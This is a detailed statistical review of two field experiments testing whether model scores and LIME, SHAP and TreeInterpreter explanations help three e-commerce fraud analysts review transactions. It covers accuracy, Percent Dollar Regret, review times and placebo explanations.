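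The team tested six hypotheses. They expected the score and the explanations each to improve the analysts' performance, and the three explanation methods to differ in their effects. They also expected the analysts to rate the methods differently, and the score and the explanations each to make the analysts agree more with one another. The researchers asked three short questions after every explained case to collect the ratings, and gave all three analysts some of the same transactions, about an eighth of the total in each stage, to measure agreement.

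### The analysts and the transactions

The three analysts were experienced users of the fraud-detection system in the experiment. They reviewed transactions from November 2019, for which the researchers already had fraud labels. All the transactions came from the review band, and the analysts could only approve or decline them.

The researchers chose a sample that was half fraudulent, although fraud usually makes up about 15 percent of transactions in the band. A balanced sample makes recall easier to measure, since a typical set of 200 transactions from the band would include only about 30 frauds. It also means that analysts see a far higher share of fraud than they do at work.

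The full sample had 1,300 transactions. The researchers assigned 200 to the data-only condition, 200 to the score condition and 300 to each explanation method. Every analyst reviewed 100 transactions with LIME, 100 with TreeInterpreter and 100 with SHAP, so no method could get better results just because a faster or more accurate analyst had reviewed more of its cases.

### How the researchers set the sample size

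The researchers had no earlier figures on how accurate these analysts were, so they could not calculate a sample size for the first two stages. They chose 200 transactions for each stage as a compromise between rigour and the time the analysts could spare. They then used the results to calculate how many transactions the third stage needed.

Such a calculation requires three choices. The researchers set the significance threshold, which is the risk of declaring a difference where none exists, at 0.10. They set power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, at 0.90, leaving a 10 percent risk of missing one. They made the two risks equal because they considered the errors equally serious. A threshold of 0.05 is more common, so some results that count as significant in this experiment would not in many others.

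The last choice was the smallest difference worth detecting, which they set at 15 percentage points. The textbook formula for comparing two proportions shows what this means in practice:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

$n$ is the number of cases in each condition, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two proportions. With the researchers' settings, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 1.282. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 51 to 66 percent would take about 180 reviews per condition. Detecting a rise in recall from 25 to 40 percent would take about 160 fraudulent transactions, or 320 transactions when half are fraudulent. The researchers' choice of 300 is therefore reasonable for an effect of 15 points.

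Smaller effects take many more reviews to detect, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 51 to 59 percent, close to the rise in the experiment when analysts also saw explanations, would take about 660 reviews per condition. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

Jesus and colleagues compared accuracy, recall and the false positive rate using chi-squared tests, which check whether the counts of right and wrong decisions differ more than expected by chance. Review times are usually skewed by a few very long reviews, so they compared these using tests based on ranks. The Mann-Whitney test, for example, sorts the times from two conditions into a single list and checks whether one condition's times tend to come earlier. One review that lasts ten minutes because the analyst took a phone call can noticeably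 raise the average but hardly affects the ranks.

Making several comparisons raises the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. The researchers therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes the p-values larger. With three comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next smallest by two.

### Accuracy and speed

| Condition | Transactions | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean time |
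|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The comparisons below are the ones that bear on the main hypotheses. No difference in recall or in the false positive rate was significant.

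| Comparison | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Score against data only | 11.0 points lower, significant (p = 0.08) | 14.9 s shorter, significant (p < 0.01) |
| Explanations against data only | 2.3 to 5.5 points lower, not significant | 9.2 to 16.5 s shorter, significant for all three methods |
| Explanations against score | 5.5 to 8.7 points higher, not significant | From 1.6 s shorter to 5.7 s longer, not significant |
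| Explanation methods against each other | Up to 3.2 points apart, not significant | TreeInterpreter differed significantly from LIME (p < 0.01) and SHAP (p = 0.091) |

The researchers had expected the score to help, but accuracy fell from 62.0 to 51.0 percent when the analysts could see it. This was the only significant difference in accuracy, and its reported p-value of 0.08 would not have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. A simple test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction, and three times that is close to the reported value. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 3 points to one of about 19.

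With the score, the analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud and declined a larger share of the legitimate orders. If the score had only made them more lenient, they would have missed more fraud but declined fewer legitimate orders. Neither change was significant by itself, but together they suggest that the analysts became worse at telling fraudulent orders from legitimate ones. Jesus and colleagues say a possible reason is that scores in the review band are close to the decision threshold and so are more uncertain.

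With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, and the false positive rate was lower for all three methods. None of these improvements was significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the first experiment had found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues state that it was not significant.

The explanations may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. The same simple test that gives a p-value of 0.03 for the fall in accuracy gives about 0.06 for the difference between SHAP and the score alone. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the second p-value to well above 0.10. The evidence that SHAP helped is therefore only slightly weaker than the evidence that the score did harm, and neither is strong.

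All these tests treat the reviews as independent, but the same three analysts made all the decisions. If one analyst had misread the scores, for example, the mistakes would affect a third of the reviews in the score condition. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the p-values suggest.

The results on speed are clearer. Reviews were about 25 percent shorter with the score than with data only, which would save an analyst roughly 50 minutes over 200 orders. Reviews with each of the explanation methods were also significantly shorter than with data only. Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change review time. Jesus and colleagues write that all three methods increased the time compared with the score alone, but in their figures the average time for TreeInterpreter is slightly lower.

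The results show less clearly which explanation method was fastest. Of the three methods, TreeInterpreter had the lowest average time but the weakest statistical evidence of a difference from data only (p = 0.09), while LIME had the highest average time and the strongest evidence (p = 0.0001). Since the test uses ranks, this could happen if most LIME reviews were short and a few very long ones raised the average. In that case, the significant difference between LIME and TreeInterpreter would mean that a typical review was faster with LIME. Jesus and colleagues instead conclude that TreeInterpreter led to faster decisions. The mismatch between the averages and the p-values could also arise if the paper swapped the two p-values.

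### How much better than approving everything?

Half the orders in the sample were fraudulent, so approving every order or tossing a coin would have given an accuracy of 50 percent. The analysts reached 62.0 percent at best, and with the score alone they did hardly better than chance.

The analysts did so poorly mainly because they approved most of the fraud. They declined only between 19 and 25 percent of the orders in each condition, although about half were fraudulent. When they had only the data, they made 76 mistakes in 200 reviews, and 59 of these were frauds they approved.

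The 50 percent baseline is not quite right for every condition, however. Rearranging the accuracy formula given earlier gives the share of fraud in each condition:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{recall}}$$

This gives $(0.843 - 0.620)/(0.843 - 0.359)$, or 46 percent, for the data-only condition, 53 percent for the score condition, and about 50 percent for each explanation method. The transactions that all three analysts reviewed may have caused the imbalance. If each of these transactions counted three times in the results, a few extra frauds among them would have shifted the total.

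The data-only condition thus had the least fraud and the score condition had the most. Because the analysts approved most orders, this difference explains some of the 11-point gap between the two conditions.

One way to remove this effect is to subtract the false positive rate from recall. The difference measures how much more often the analysts declined fraudulent orders than legitimate ones, and it does not depend on how many of each there were. Someone who declined orders at random would score zero on average.

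| Condition | Share of fraud | Accuracy from approving everything | Analysts' accuracy | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 46% | 54% | 62.0% | 20 points |
| Score | 53% | 47% | 51.0% | 5 points |
| Score and LIME | 50% | 50% | 58.6% | 17 points |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 50% | 50% | 56.5% | 13 points |
| Score and SHAP | 50% | 50% | 59.7% | 19 points |

The score condition is still the worst, but the evidence against it is weaker. The drop from 20 points to 5 has a p-value of about 0.08, or about 0.25 after correcting for three comparisons. The accuracy gap shrinks from 11 points to about 7 if it is recalculated as though exactly half the transactions in each condition were fraudulent.

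The comparison between data only and SHAP also changes, because the two differ by only one point on this measure, and chance alone could produce a much larger difference. The experiment gives little reason to think that analysts decide better from the data alone than with a score and a SHAP explanation. SHAP reviews were also about 14 seconds shorter, although the analysts had more practice by then.

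### How the explanations differed

After the experiment, Jesus and colleagues compared the six-feature lists that the three methods produced for the same transactions. Of the model's 111 features, 34 appeared in at least one of LIME's lists, 89 in at least one of SHAP's and 107 in at least one of TreeInterpreter's. LIME's most common feature appeared in 89.7 percent of its explanations, while TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3 percent. An analyst working with LIME would thus have seen many of the same features from one transaction to the next.

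The researchers did not test why LIME's lists varied so little. A likely reason is that LIME's explanation of an order depends only on the bins that the order's features fall into, as Garreau and von Luxburg show. Two orders whose features all fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores.

Because the weights described earlier are nearly equal, a feature's coefficient also hardly depends on the order's other features. "Account is new", for example, gets about the same coefficient whether or not the addresses match. A numerical feature split into four bins has only four possible values, and the features with the largest average effects will fill most of the lists. TreeInterpreter's contributions, by contrast, can change a good deal from one order to the next.

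Greater variety does not make an explanation better, since a program that picked six features at random for each order would soon have used all 111. The right amount of variety depends on how much the model's reasons differ from one order to the next, which a count of features does not measure.

The researchers also measured how far two methods agreed about the same transaction. They counted the features that appeared on both lists and divided by six:

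$$\text{overlap}(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|\,\text{top six of } E_1 \,\cap\, \text{top six of } E_2\,|}{6}$$

| Pair of methods | Average overlap | Shared features out of six |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0% | 3.2 |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0% | 2.5 |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5% | 1.4 |

Two lists chosen at random from 111 features would share about 5 percent of their features, so the methods agreed much more than expected by chance. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which both use the structure of the trees, agreed the most. Even so, nearly half of the features an analyst saw with one would have differed with the other. For LIME and TreeInterpreter, more than four of the six would have differed.

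The overlap also ignores the direction of each feature's effect. If one method showed the age of the account in red, as a reason for suspicion, and another showed it in green, as a reason against suspicion, this would still count as agreement.

Such disagreement is common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most relied heavily on the top five to ten features, so differences in those features were a serious problem for them. Krishna and colleagues defined the same overlap measure, which they called feature agreement, and a stricter version that also requires the directions to match.

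Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed, and disagreement seemed to increase with more features and more complex models. The merchant's forest is complex and uses many features. In a separate survey, they asked people with experience of these methods how they decide between conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of the answers, respondents either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

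Some of LIME's disagreement with the other methods may be random. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) repeatedly explained a random forest's predictions with LIME and with a version of SHAP that also samples randomly. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. Patel gave LIME 5,000 artificial cases, as Jesus and colleagues did, but used only 12 features and turned off LIME's usual division of feature values into bins. The noise could well be greater with 111 features and the same number of cases. The fixed random seed in the fraud experiment did not remove this noise, because each list still depended on one random draw.

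The analysts saw only one explanation for each transaction, so they never had to choose between conflicting lists. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between methods, even though the lists were often very different. The analysts may have made little use of the content, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, since the methods were at most 3.2 points apart and the researchers had planned for differences of 15.

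A much larger study from Feedzai and the University of Porto later found a similar pattern among versions of SHAP. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of calculating Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version made people more accurate than they were without an explanation, although several made them more confident.

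### The researchers' conclusions

Jesus and colleagues conclude that the three methods had a worse effect than they had hoped. They think the results suggest a trade-off, with information from the model making analysts faster but less accurate. They warn companies against choosing a popular explanation method without testing its effect on the people who will use it. They also report that the analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations varied so little.

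The warning is well supported, since none of the methods produced a demonstrable gain in accuracy and their lists differed widely. The trade-off is less certain. According to the paper's conclusion, analysts decided significantly better with data only than when they also had information from the model, but the difference was significant only for the score without an explanation. That result depends on 200 reviews in each condition, a threshold of 0.10 and an uneven share of fraud.

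The researchers say their main constraints were the small number of analysts and the analysts' limited time, which kept the sample too small to detect modest effects. They could not control how difficult each transaction was or how closely the analysts attended to the score and the explanation. Slow connections and distractions could also have affected the review times, which they consider their most volatile measure. They write that only a large randomised trial would even out such influences. They tested only one format, the list of six coloured lines, and suggest that other displays or settings could give different results.

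## The second experiment, with realistic fraud rates, money costs and placebo explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the merchant, the fraud model, the three explanation methods and the three analysts from the first experiment. They changed the parts of the design that differed from the analysts' ordinary work, because such simplifications can make an explanation look more useful than it is. A preprint appeared in June 2022 and the final version in 2024 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

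### What changed

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy, recall and false positive rate | Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) |
| Conditions | Five | Seven, including two with placebo explanations |
| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with them | 500 |
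| Questions after each transaction | Only with explanations | In every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | With all three analysts |

The lower fraud rate left fewer frauds in the samples. Five hundred transactions at 15 percent contain about 75 frauds, while the first experiment had about 100 in each smaller condition and 150 in each larger one. The second experiment therefore measures review times and the false positive rate more precisely than the first, but recall less precisely.

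No senior analyst took part, so the researchers assumed that one would always decide escalated transactions correctly and would need an extra 600 seconds for each. Under this assumption, an escalation takes more of the merchant's time but doesn't reduce its revenue.

The two placebo explanations were meant to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all. A list of reasons might change decisions whatever it contains, for example by prompting the analyst to take a second look. In the random condition, the screen showed six features chosen at random. In the irrelevant condition, it showed six details with no plausible connection to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the IP address. If TreeSHAP helps because of what it reveals about the model, analysts should do better with it than with either placebo.

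With only three analysts, the researchers could not give each condition its own group, so they randomly assigned transactions to conditions instead. They left out every transaction the analysts had seen in the first experiment. The conditions again ran in a fixed order: data only, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the two placebos. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), two members of the research team, recall in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that even this took some organising, since the analysts had to take time out of their regular work.

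### How Percent Dollar Regret works

Accuracy treats a missed fraud on a 2,000-dollar camera and a wrongly declined 10-dollar phone case as equally bad. PDR instead starts from the revenue that each decision brings in. For an order with the price $v$, there are four cases:

| Order | Decision | Revenue to the merchant | With the researchers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Approve | $(1+\lambda)\,v$ | $4v$ |
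| Legitimate | Decline | $\bigl[(1-\beta)+(1-\delta)\lambda\bigr]\,v$ | $3.2v$ |
| Fraudulent | Decline | $0$ | $0$ |
| Fraudulent | Approve | $-\alpha v$ | $-3v$ |

The symbol $\lambda$ stands for the value of the customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the present order. The researchers set it at 3, so a satisfied customer is worth four times the price of the order. For a declined customer, the probability that the merchant loses the sale ($\beta$) is 0.5, and the probability that the customer never comes back ($\delta$) is 0.1.

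The cost of a missed fraud, $\alpha$, is three times the sale price. Amarasinghe (2022) defines it in the slides for his talk *Explainable Machine Learning in Practice* as the cost of the item, as a fraction of the sale price, plus the card processor's surcharge. Those two together would rarely come to much more than the price itself, so most of the value of 3 must reflect the longer-term costs of repeat fraud and processors' penalties, which the paper also includes. The researchers based all these values on data analysis and on talks with the analysts after the experiment.

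Regret is the gap between the revenue from the right decision and the revenue from the actual one. For a legitimate order that the analyst declines, the gap is $4v - 3.2v = 0.8v$, which is $(\beta + \delta\lambda)v$ in symbols. For a fraudulent order that the analyst approves, it is $0 - (-3v) = 3v$. PDR adds up these gaps and divides by the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{declined legitimate}} (\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+ \sum_{\text{approved fraudulent}} \alpha\, v_i}{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{all legitimate}} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

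The paper gives $\alpha$ as −3, which cannot be right for this formula. With a negative $\alpha$, every missed fraud would reduce the regret, so an analyst could improve their result by approving more fraud. Amarasinghe's slides weight a missed fraud by $-\alpha$ times the price, so $\alpha$ has to be positive. The paper's minus sign probably belongs to the revenue, not the cost.

As an example, take ten orders of 100 dollars each, of which two are fraudulent. Perfect decisions on the eight legitimate orders would earn 8 × 400 = 3,200 dollars. If the analyst makes a single mistake, the PDR is

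$$\frac{0.8 \times 100}{3200} = 2.5\% \;\text{ for a wrongly declined order,} \qquad \frac{3 \times 100}{3200} \approx 9.4\% \;\text{ for a missed fraud.}$$

Accuracy is 90 percent in both cases. PDR counts the missed fraud as 3.75 times as costly.

This ratio changes which orders an analyst should decline. If an order has a probability $p$ of being fraudulent, approving it costs on average $3p$ times its price and declining it costs $0.8(1-p)$ times its price, so declining is cheaper once $p$ exceeds $0.8/3.8$, or about 21 percent. To maximise accuracy, an analyst would decline only orders that were more likely than not to be fraudulent. So an order with a 30 percent chance of fraud should be declined to keep PDR low, even though approving it is more likely to be correct.

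For comparison, declining every order would give a PDR of exactly 20 percent, whatever the orders cost. Approving every order would give about 13 percent if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average price. Escalating every order would give a PDR of zero but take more than ten minutes per order, so PDR means little without the decision times.

The percentages depend heavily on $\lambda$. If the merchant ignored future purchases, the two mistakes in the example would cost 6.3 and 37.5 percent instead of 2.5 and 9.4. A PDR of 9 percent therefore cannot be compared with a figure from a merchant that makes different assumptions. PDR is also not a share of profit, which Amarasinghe notes would have been the better basis, because the team did not have the data.

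### Results in the seven conditions

| Condition | PDR | Mean time | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
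| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

(The false positive rate for LIME looks like a slip. The other figures in its row imply about 9 percent.)

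PDR was lowest with the score alone and 0.8 to 2.7 points higher with the three real explanation methods, but none of these differences was significant. The methods also did not differ significantly from the score alone, or from each other, in accuracy, recall, false positive rate or escalations.

The score itself raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03), shortened the average decision by 28 seconds (p = 0.0001), and cut the share of escalated orders by more than half (p = 0.003). PDR improved by only 0.6 points, which Amarasinghe and colleagues do not consider appreciable. Amarasinghe's slides include the summary that the model improved decisions and the explanations did not. This holds for accuracy and speed, but not for PDR, the measure the team designed to evaluate decisions.

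The published accuracy and recall include some orders that the analysts escalated instead of deciding themselves. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* and give counts for the three real explanation methods. These counts match the published rates well only if every escalated order counts as a correct decision. With TreeSHAP, for example, 5 of the 28 frauds counted as caught were orders that the analysts had escalated. If the same rule applied in the other conditions, accuracy on the orders that the analysts decided themselves was about 75 percent with data only and 82 percent with the score. The score's benefit is then slightly larger than the published figures suggest, because the analysts escalated more often without it.

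Across the three methods, 11 percent of the orders that analysts approved were fraudulent, compared with 34 percent of those they declined. The break-even point of 21 percent lies between these rates, so on average, approving the first group and declining the second each cost less than the opposite decision would have. Of the 43 escalated orders, 15 (35 percent) were fraudulent, nearly the same share as among the declined orders.

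### Why accuracy rose and PDR did not

The analysts were more accurate with the score, almost entirely because they declined far fewer legitimate orders. They caught hardly any more fraud. In a batch of 100 orders, 15 of them fraudulent, they would wrongly decline about 10 orders instead of about 16, and would catch between 7 and 8 frauds either way.

PDR gives these orders little weight. If all orders had the same price, 5.7 fewer wrong refusals per 100 orders would save $5.7 \times 0.8 = 4.6$ times that price. Perfect decisions would earn $85 \times 4 = 340$ times the price, so the saving is 1.3 percentage points of PDR. Catching 1.5 more frauds per 100 orders would have saved as much but raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

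The actual improvement in PDR was smaller still. Order prices must account for most of the difference, since a few mistakes on expensive orders can outweigh many on cheap ones. The difference is more striking for LIME. If every order had cost the same, its error rates would have given a PDR of about 10 percent, close to that of the other methods. The published figure is 11.6 percent, probably because the mistakes in that condition involved more expensive orders.

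The analysts' higher PDR with LIME was at least partly due to bad luck in which transactions were drawn. Martin and colleagues calculated what the PDR would have been if the fraud model had decided the same orders alone. It was 10.2 percent on TreeInterpreter's orders, 10.9 percent on TreeSHAP's and 16.4 percent on LIME's. The model's decisions do not depend on the explanation shown next to the score, so LIME's orders must have been harder to judge, or mistakes on them must have cost more. The analysts' result is therefore weak evidence against LIME.

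Since the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are estimates, Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the calculation with other values, and their conclusions did not change. This is plausible given the error rates. The analysts had a lower false positive rate and a slightly higher recall with the score than with data only, so if all orders had the same price, the score would give a lower PDR at any positive costs. With TreeSHAP, they had a slightly lower false positive rate than with the score alone but a much lower recall. If prices were equal, TreeSHAP would give a lower PDR than the score alone only if a missed fraud cost the merchant less than about 0.6 times the price of the order, and this merchant thought the cost was several times the price.

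### Where the time went

The mean decision times reflect both how long the analysts spent reading and how often they escalated, because Amarasinghe and colleagues included the 600-second penalty for escalating in the means. They name the fall in escalations as a significant reason for the faster decisions with the score, which would make little sense if they had left the penalty out.

The penalty adds 600 seconds times the share of escalated orders to each mean, and one can subtract it again:

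| Condition | Mean time | Part due to escalations | Analysts' own review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 35.4 s | 43.8 s |
| Score | 51.3 s | 13.2 s | 38.1 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 19.2 s | 48.1 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 16.8 s | 48.8 s |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 s | 15.6 s | 42.1 s |
| Score and random features | 56.3 s | 7.2 s | 49.1 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 s | 9.6 s | 52.6 s |

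The review times in the last column range from 38 to 53 seconds. The same analysts took 43 to 60 seconds per order in the first experiment, which had no escalations, so the corrected figures are believable.

With the correction, the score saved 28 seconds per order, the largest effect in the experiment. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations and about 6 from faster reviews. Analysts who saw the score read the order only a little faster, but they were much more willing to decide it themselves. The actual saving depends on how long a senior analyst needs for an escalated order. If that were five minutes instead of ten, the score would save about 17 seconds per order.

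The explanations, by contrast, added more time through longer reviews than through escalations. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds to the mean, about 6 from escalations and 10 from longer reviews. TreeInterpreter added about 4 seconds from escalations and 11 from longer reviews. LIME added about 6 seconds in total, which was not significant. Ten seconds is a believable time for reading six coloured lines and comparing them with the rest of the screen, and over 200 orders it would add up to a little more than half an hour.

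Amarasinghe and colleagues also ran linear regressions that controlled for the analyst and the order's value, because the three analysts might work at different speeds. The score shortened decisions by 27.9 seconds (p = 0.001). Compared with the score alone, TreeSHAP lengthened them by 15.9 seconds (p = 0.02) and TreeInterpreter by 14.2 seconds (p = 0.03). These estimates are almost the same as the unadjusted differences between the means, so neither a slow analyst nor a run of expensive orders produced the effects. The regressions cannot show whether other analysts would respond the same way.

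The regressions used times that included the penalty, which makes the slowdown look less certain than it may be. Each additional escalation among 500 orders raises the mean by 1.2 seconds, so TreeSHAP's 6 seconds of added penalty come from just five escalations (16 compared with 11). With such small numbers, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two conditions by about 6 seconds. The p-value of 0.02 implies a total uncertainty of about 7 seconds, so most of the noise seems to come from the escalations rather than the analysts' own reviews. The 10 seconds of additional reading may well be the most reliable effect of the explanations, although nobody has published a test of it.

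### What the placebo explanations did

The analysts decided about as well with placebo explanations as with real ones. PDR was 9.0 percent with random features and 9.7 percent with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7 to 11.6 percent for the three real methods. Amarasinghe and colleagues also describe the accuracy, recall and false positive rates as similar. The analysts did notice a difference, since they reported less confidence with the placebos.

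In the placebo condition with irrelevant features, the analysts caught 23 of about 77 frauds, compared with 37 of 75 with the score alone. A simple test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.01 before any correction. The experiment allows dozens of such comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance, so this difference does not establish that useless information distracted the analysts from the fraud.

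The order of the conditions is another possible explanation. The analysts approved 72 percent of the orders at the start of the experiment, 81 percent when they first saw the score and about 86 percent in the two placebo conditions at the end. People who approve more orders will miss more fraud, whatever the screen shows them. The analysts may have become more lenient as they got used to the task, which would have lowered recall most in the last conditions.

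Irrelevant features also slowed the analysts down by about 11 seconds compared with the score alone (p = 0.08), which is similar to the delay from the real explanations. The similarity suggests that the delay comes from having another list to look at, and that a better list would not necessarily remove it.

The comparison between TreeSHAP and random features is harder to interpret. Decisions took 11 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with random features (p = 0.08), and the analysts escalated 3.2 percent of the orders with TreeSHAP and 1.2 percent with random features (p = 0.03). Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the random features near the end, by which time they could have learned to ignore unhelpful lists.

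The corrected times fit this account poorly. A difference of two percentage points in escalations accounts for 12 seconds, which is more than the whole gap. The analysts' own reviews took about 48 seconds with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features. If they had learned to skip the list, their reviews should have become faster. Instead, the change was in how often they asked for help, which could be due to practice, the growing leniency or something in TreeSHAP's lists that made them hesitate.

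### How large a benefit the experiment could have missed

Even with 500 transactions per condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of explanations on PDR. Calculating its statistical power from the results would not show whether it was too small.

Researchers often calculate power after an experiment by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call using such figures to interpret results "fundamentally flawed", because the figures only restate the p-value. For example, Lakens (2014) notes that a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50 percent.

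Confidence intervals are more useful, because they show which effects are compatible with the data. Martin and colleagues published 90 percent intervals for the analysts' PDR in four of the conditions. Treating the conditions as independent samples, one can combine the intervals into a rough interval for each difference:

| Condition | Analysts' PDR | 90% interval | Difference from the score alone | Rough 90% interval for the difference |
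|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.2% | 6.8 to 11.2% | | |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 7.8 to 11.6% | +0.5 points | −2.4 to +3.4 points |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 8.1 to 11.9% | +0.8 points | −2.1 to +3.7 points |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 8.7 to 14.5% | +2.4 points | −1.2 to +6.0 points |

(Martin and colleagues obtained 9.2 percent for the score condition, where the original paper has 8.9. They suspect a difference in how the two teams prepared the data or left out the analysts' warm-up cases.)

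The data are therefore compatible with TreeSHAP reducing PDR by as much as 2.4 points, about a quarter of the losses that remained with the score alone. They are equally compatible with TreeSHAP increasing it by more than 3 points. Averaging the three methods narrows the range somewhat, to between a 1.3-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase. The best estimates all suggest harm, but a moderate benefit remains possible.

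With intervals of this width, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between TreeSHAP and the score only if the true difference is about 4.4 points. To make a difference that large, an explanation would have had to remove nearly half of the analysts' remaining losses.

Much smaller differences would still matter to a merchant. Suppose analysts review 1,000 orders of 100 dollars each, 150 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 340,000 dollars, counting future purchases, so a reduction of 2.4 points would be worth about 8,200 dollars, or 8 dollars per order. An increase of 3.4 points would cost nearly 12 dollars per order. If an analyst's time is worth 30 dollars an hour, the 16 seconds that TreeSHAP added would cost about 13 cents.

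Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced business utility because they slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. The slowdown is well supported for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, but its monetary cost is tiny compared with the gains and losses in PDR that the experiment could not rule out. The experiment therefore leaves open whether explanations improve or worsen PDR, which matters more to a merchant than the slowdown.

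## Why the two experiments disagree, and what both leave uncertain

The two experiments disagree most about the effect of showing analysts the score. When the three analysts could see it, their accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points in the first experiment and rose by 5.6 points in the second. The experiments disagree less about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one, but the first experiment found only an uncertain, non-significant gain from explanations over the score alone, and the second found no gain.

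In both experiments, analysts took longest to review orders with data only. In the second, this result depends on the time penalty for escalations. Without the penalty, reviews took longer with TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or either placebo than with data only. Both experiments also found that analysts reviewed orders faster with the score than with data only, and this finding is firmer because it holds with or without the penalty.

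### Comparing the experiments at the same share of fraud

The obvious suspect is the share of fraud, which was 50 percent in the first experiment and 15 percent in the second. Jesus and colleagues reached 50 percent by adding more frauds from the review band, not by choosing unusual ones. If the analysts judged each order on its merits, their recall and false positive rate should therefore have been about the same in a sample with 15 percent fraud. Putting those two rates into the accuracy formula with the lower base rate gives, for data only,

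$$0.15 \times 35.9\% + 0.85 \times (100\% - 15.7\%) \approx 77.0\%$$

| Condition | First experiment, as published | First experiment, reweighted to 15% fraud | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

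Reweighting removes most of the disagreement between the two experiments. Their results now differ by less than 3 points in four of the five conditions, but still differ by 10 points in the score condition.

The ranking within the first experiment changes too, and all three explanation conditions now beat data only by 1.1 to 3.5 points. With explanations, the analysts caught less fraud than with data only but wrongly declined fewer legitimate orders, and legitimate orders count for more when they make up most of the sample. SHAP beats data only when less than 44 percent of the orders are fraudulent, LIME when less than 39 percent are, and TreeInterpreter when less than 23 percent are. The first paper's finding that analysts are most accurate with data only therefore depends on a share of fraud that this merchant's analysts never see at work.

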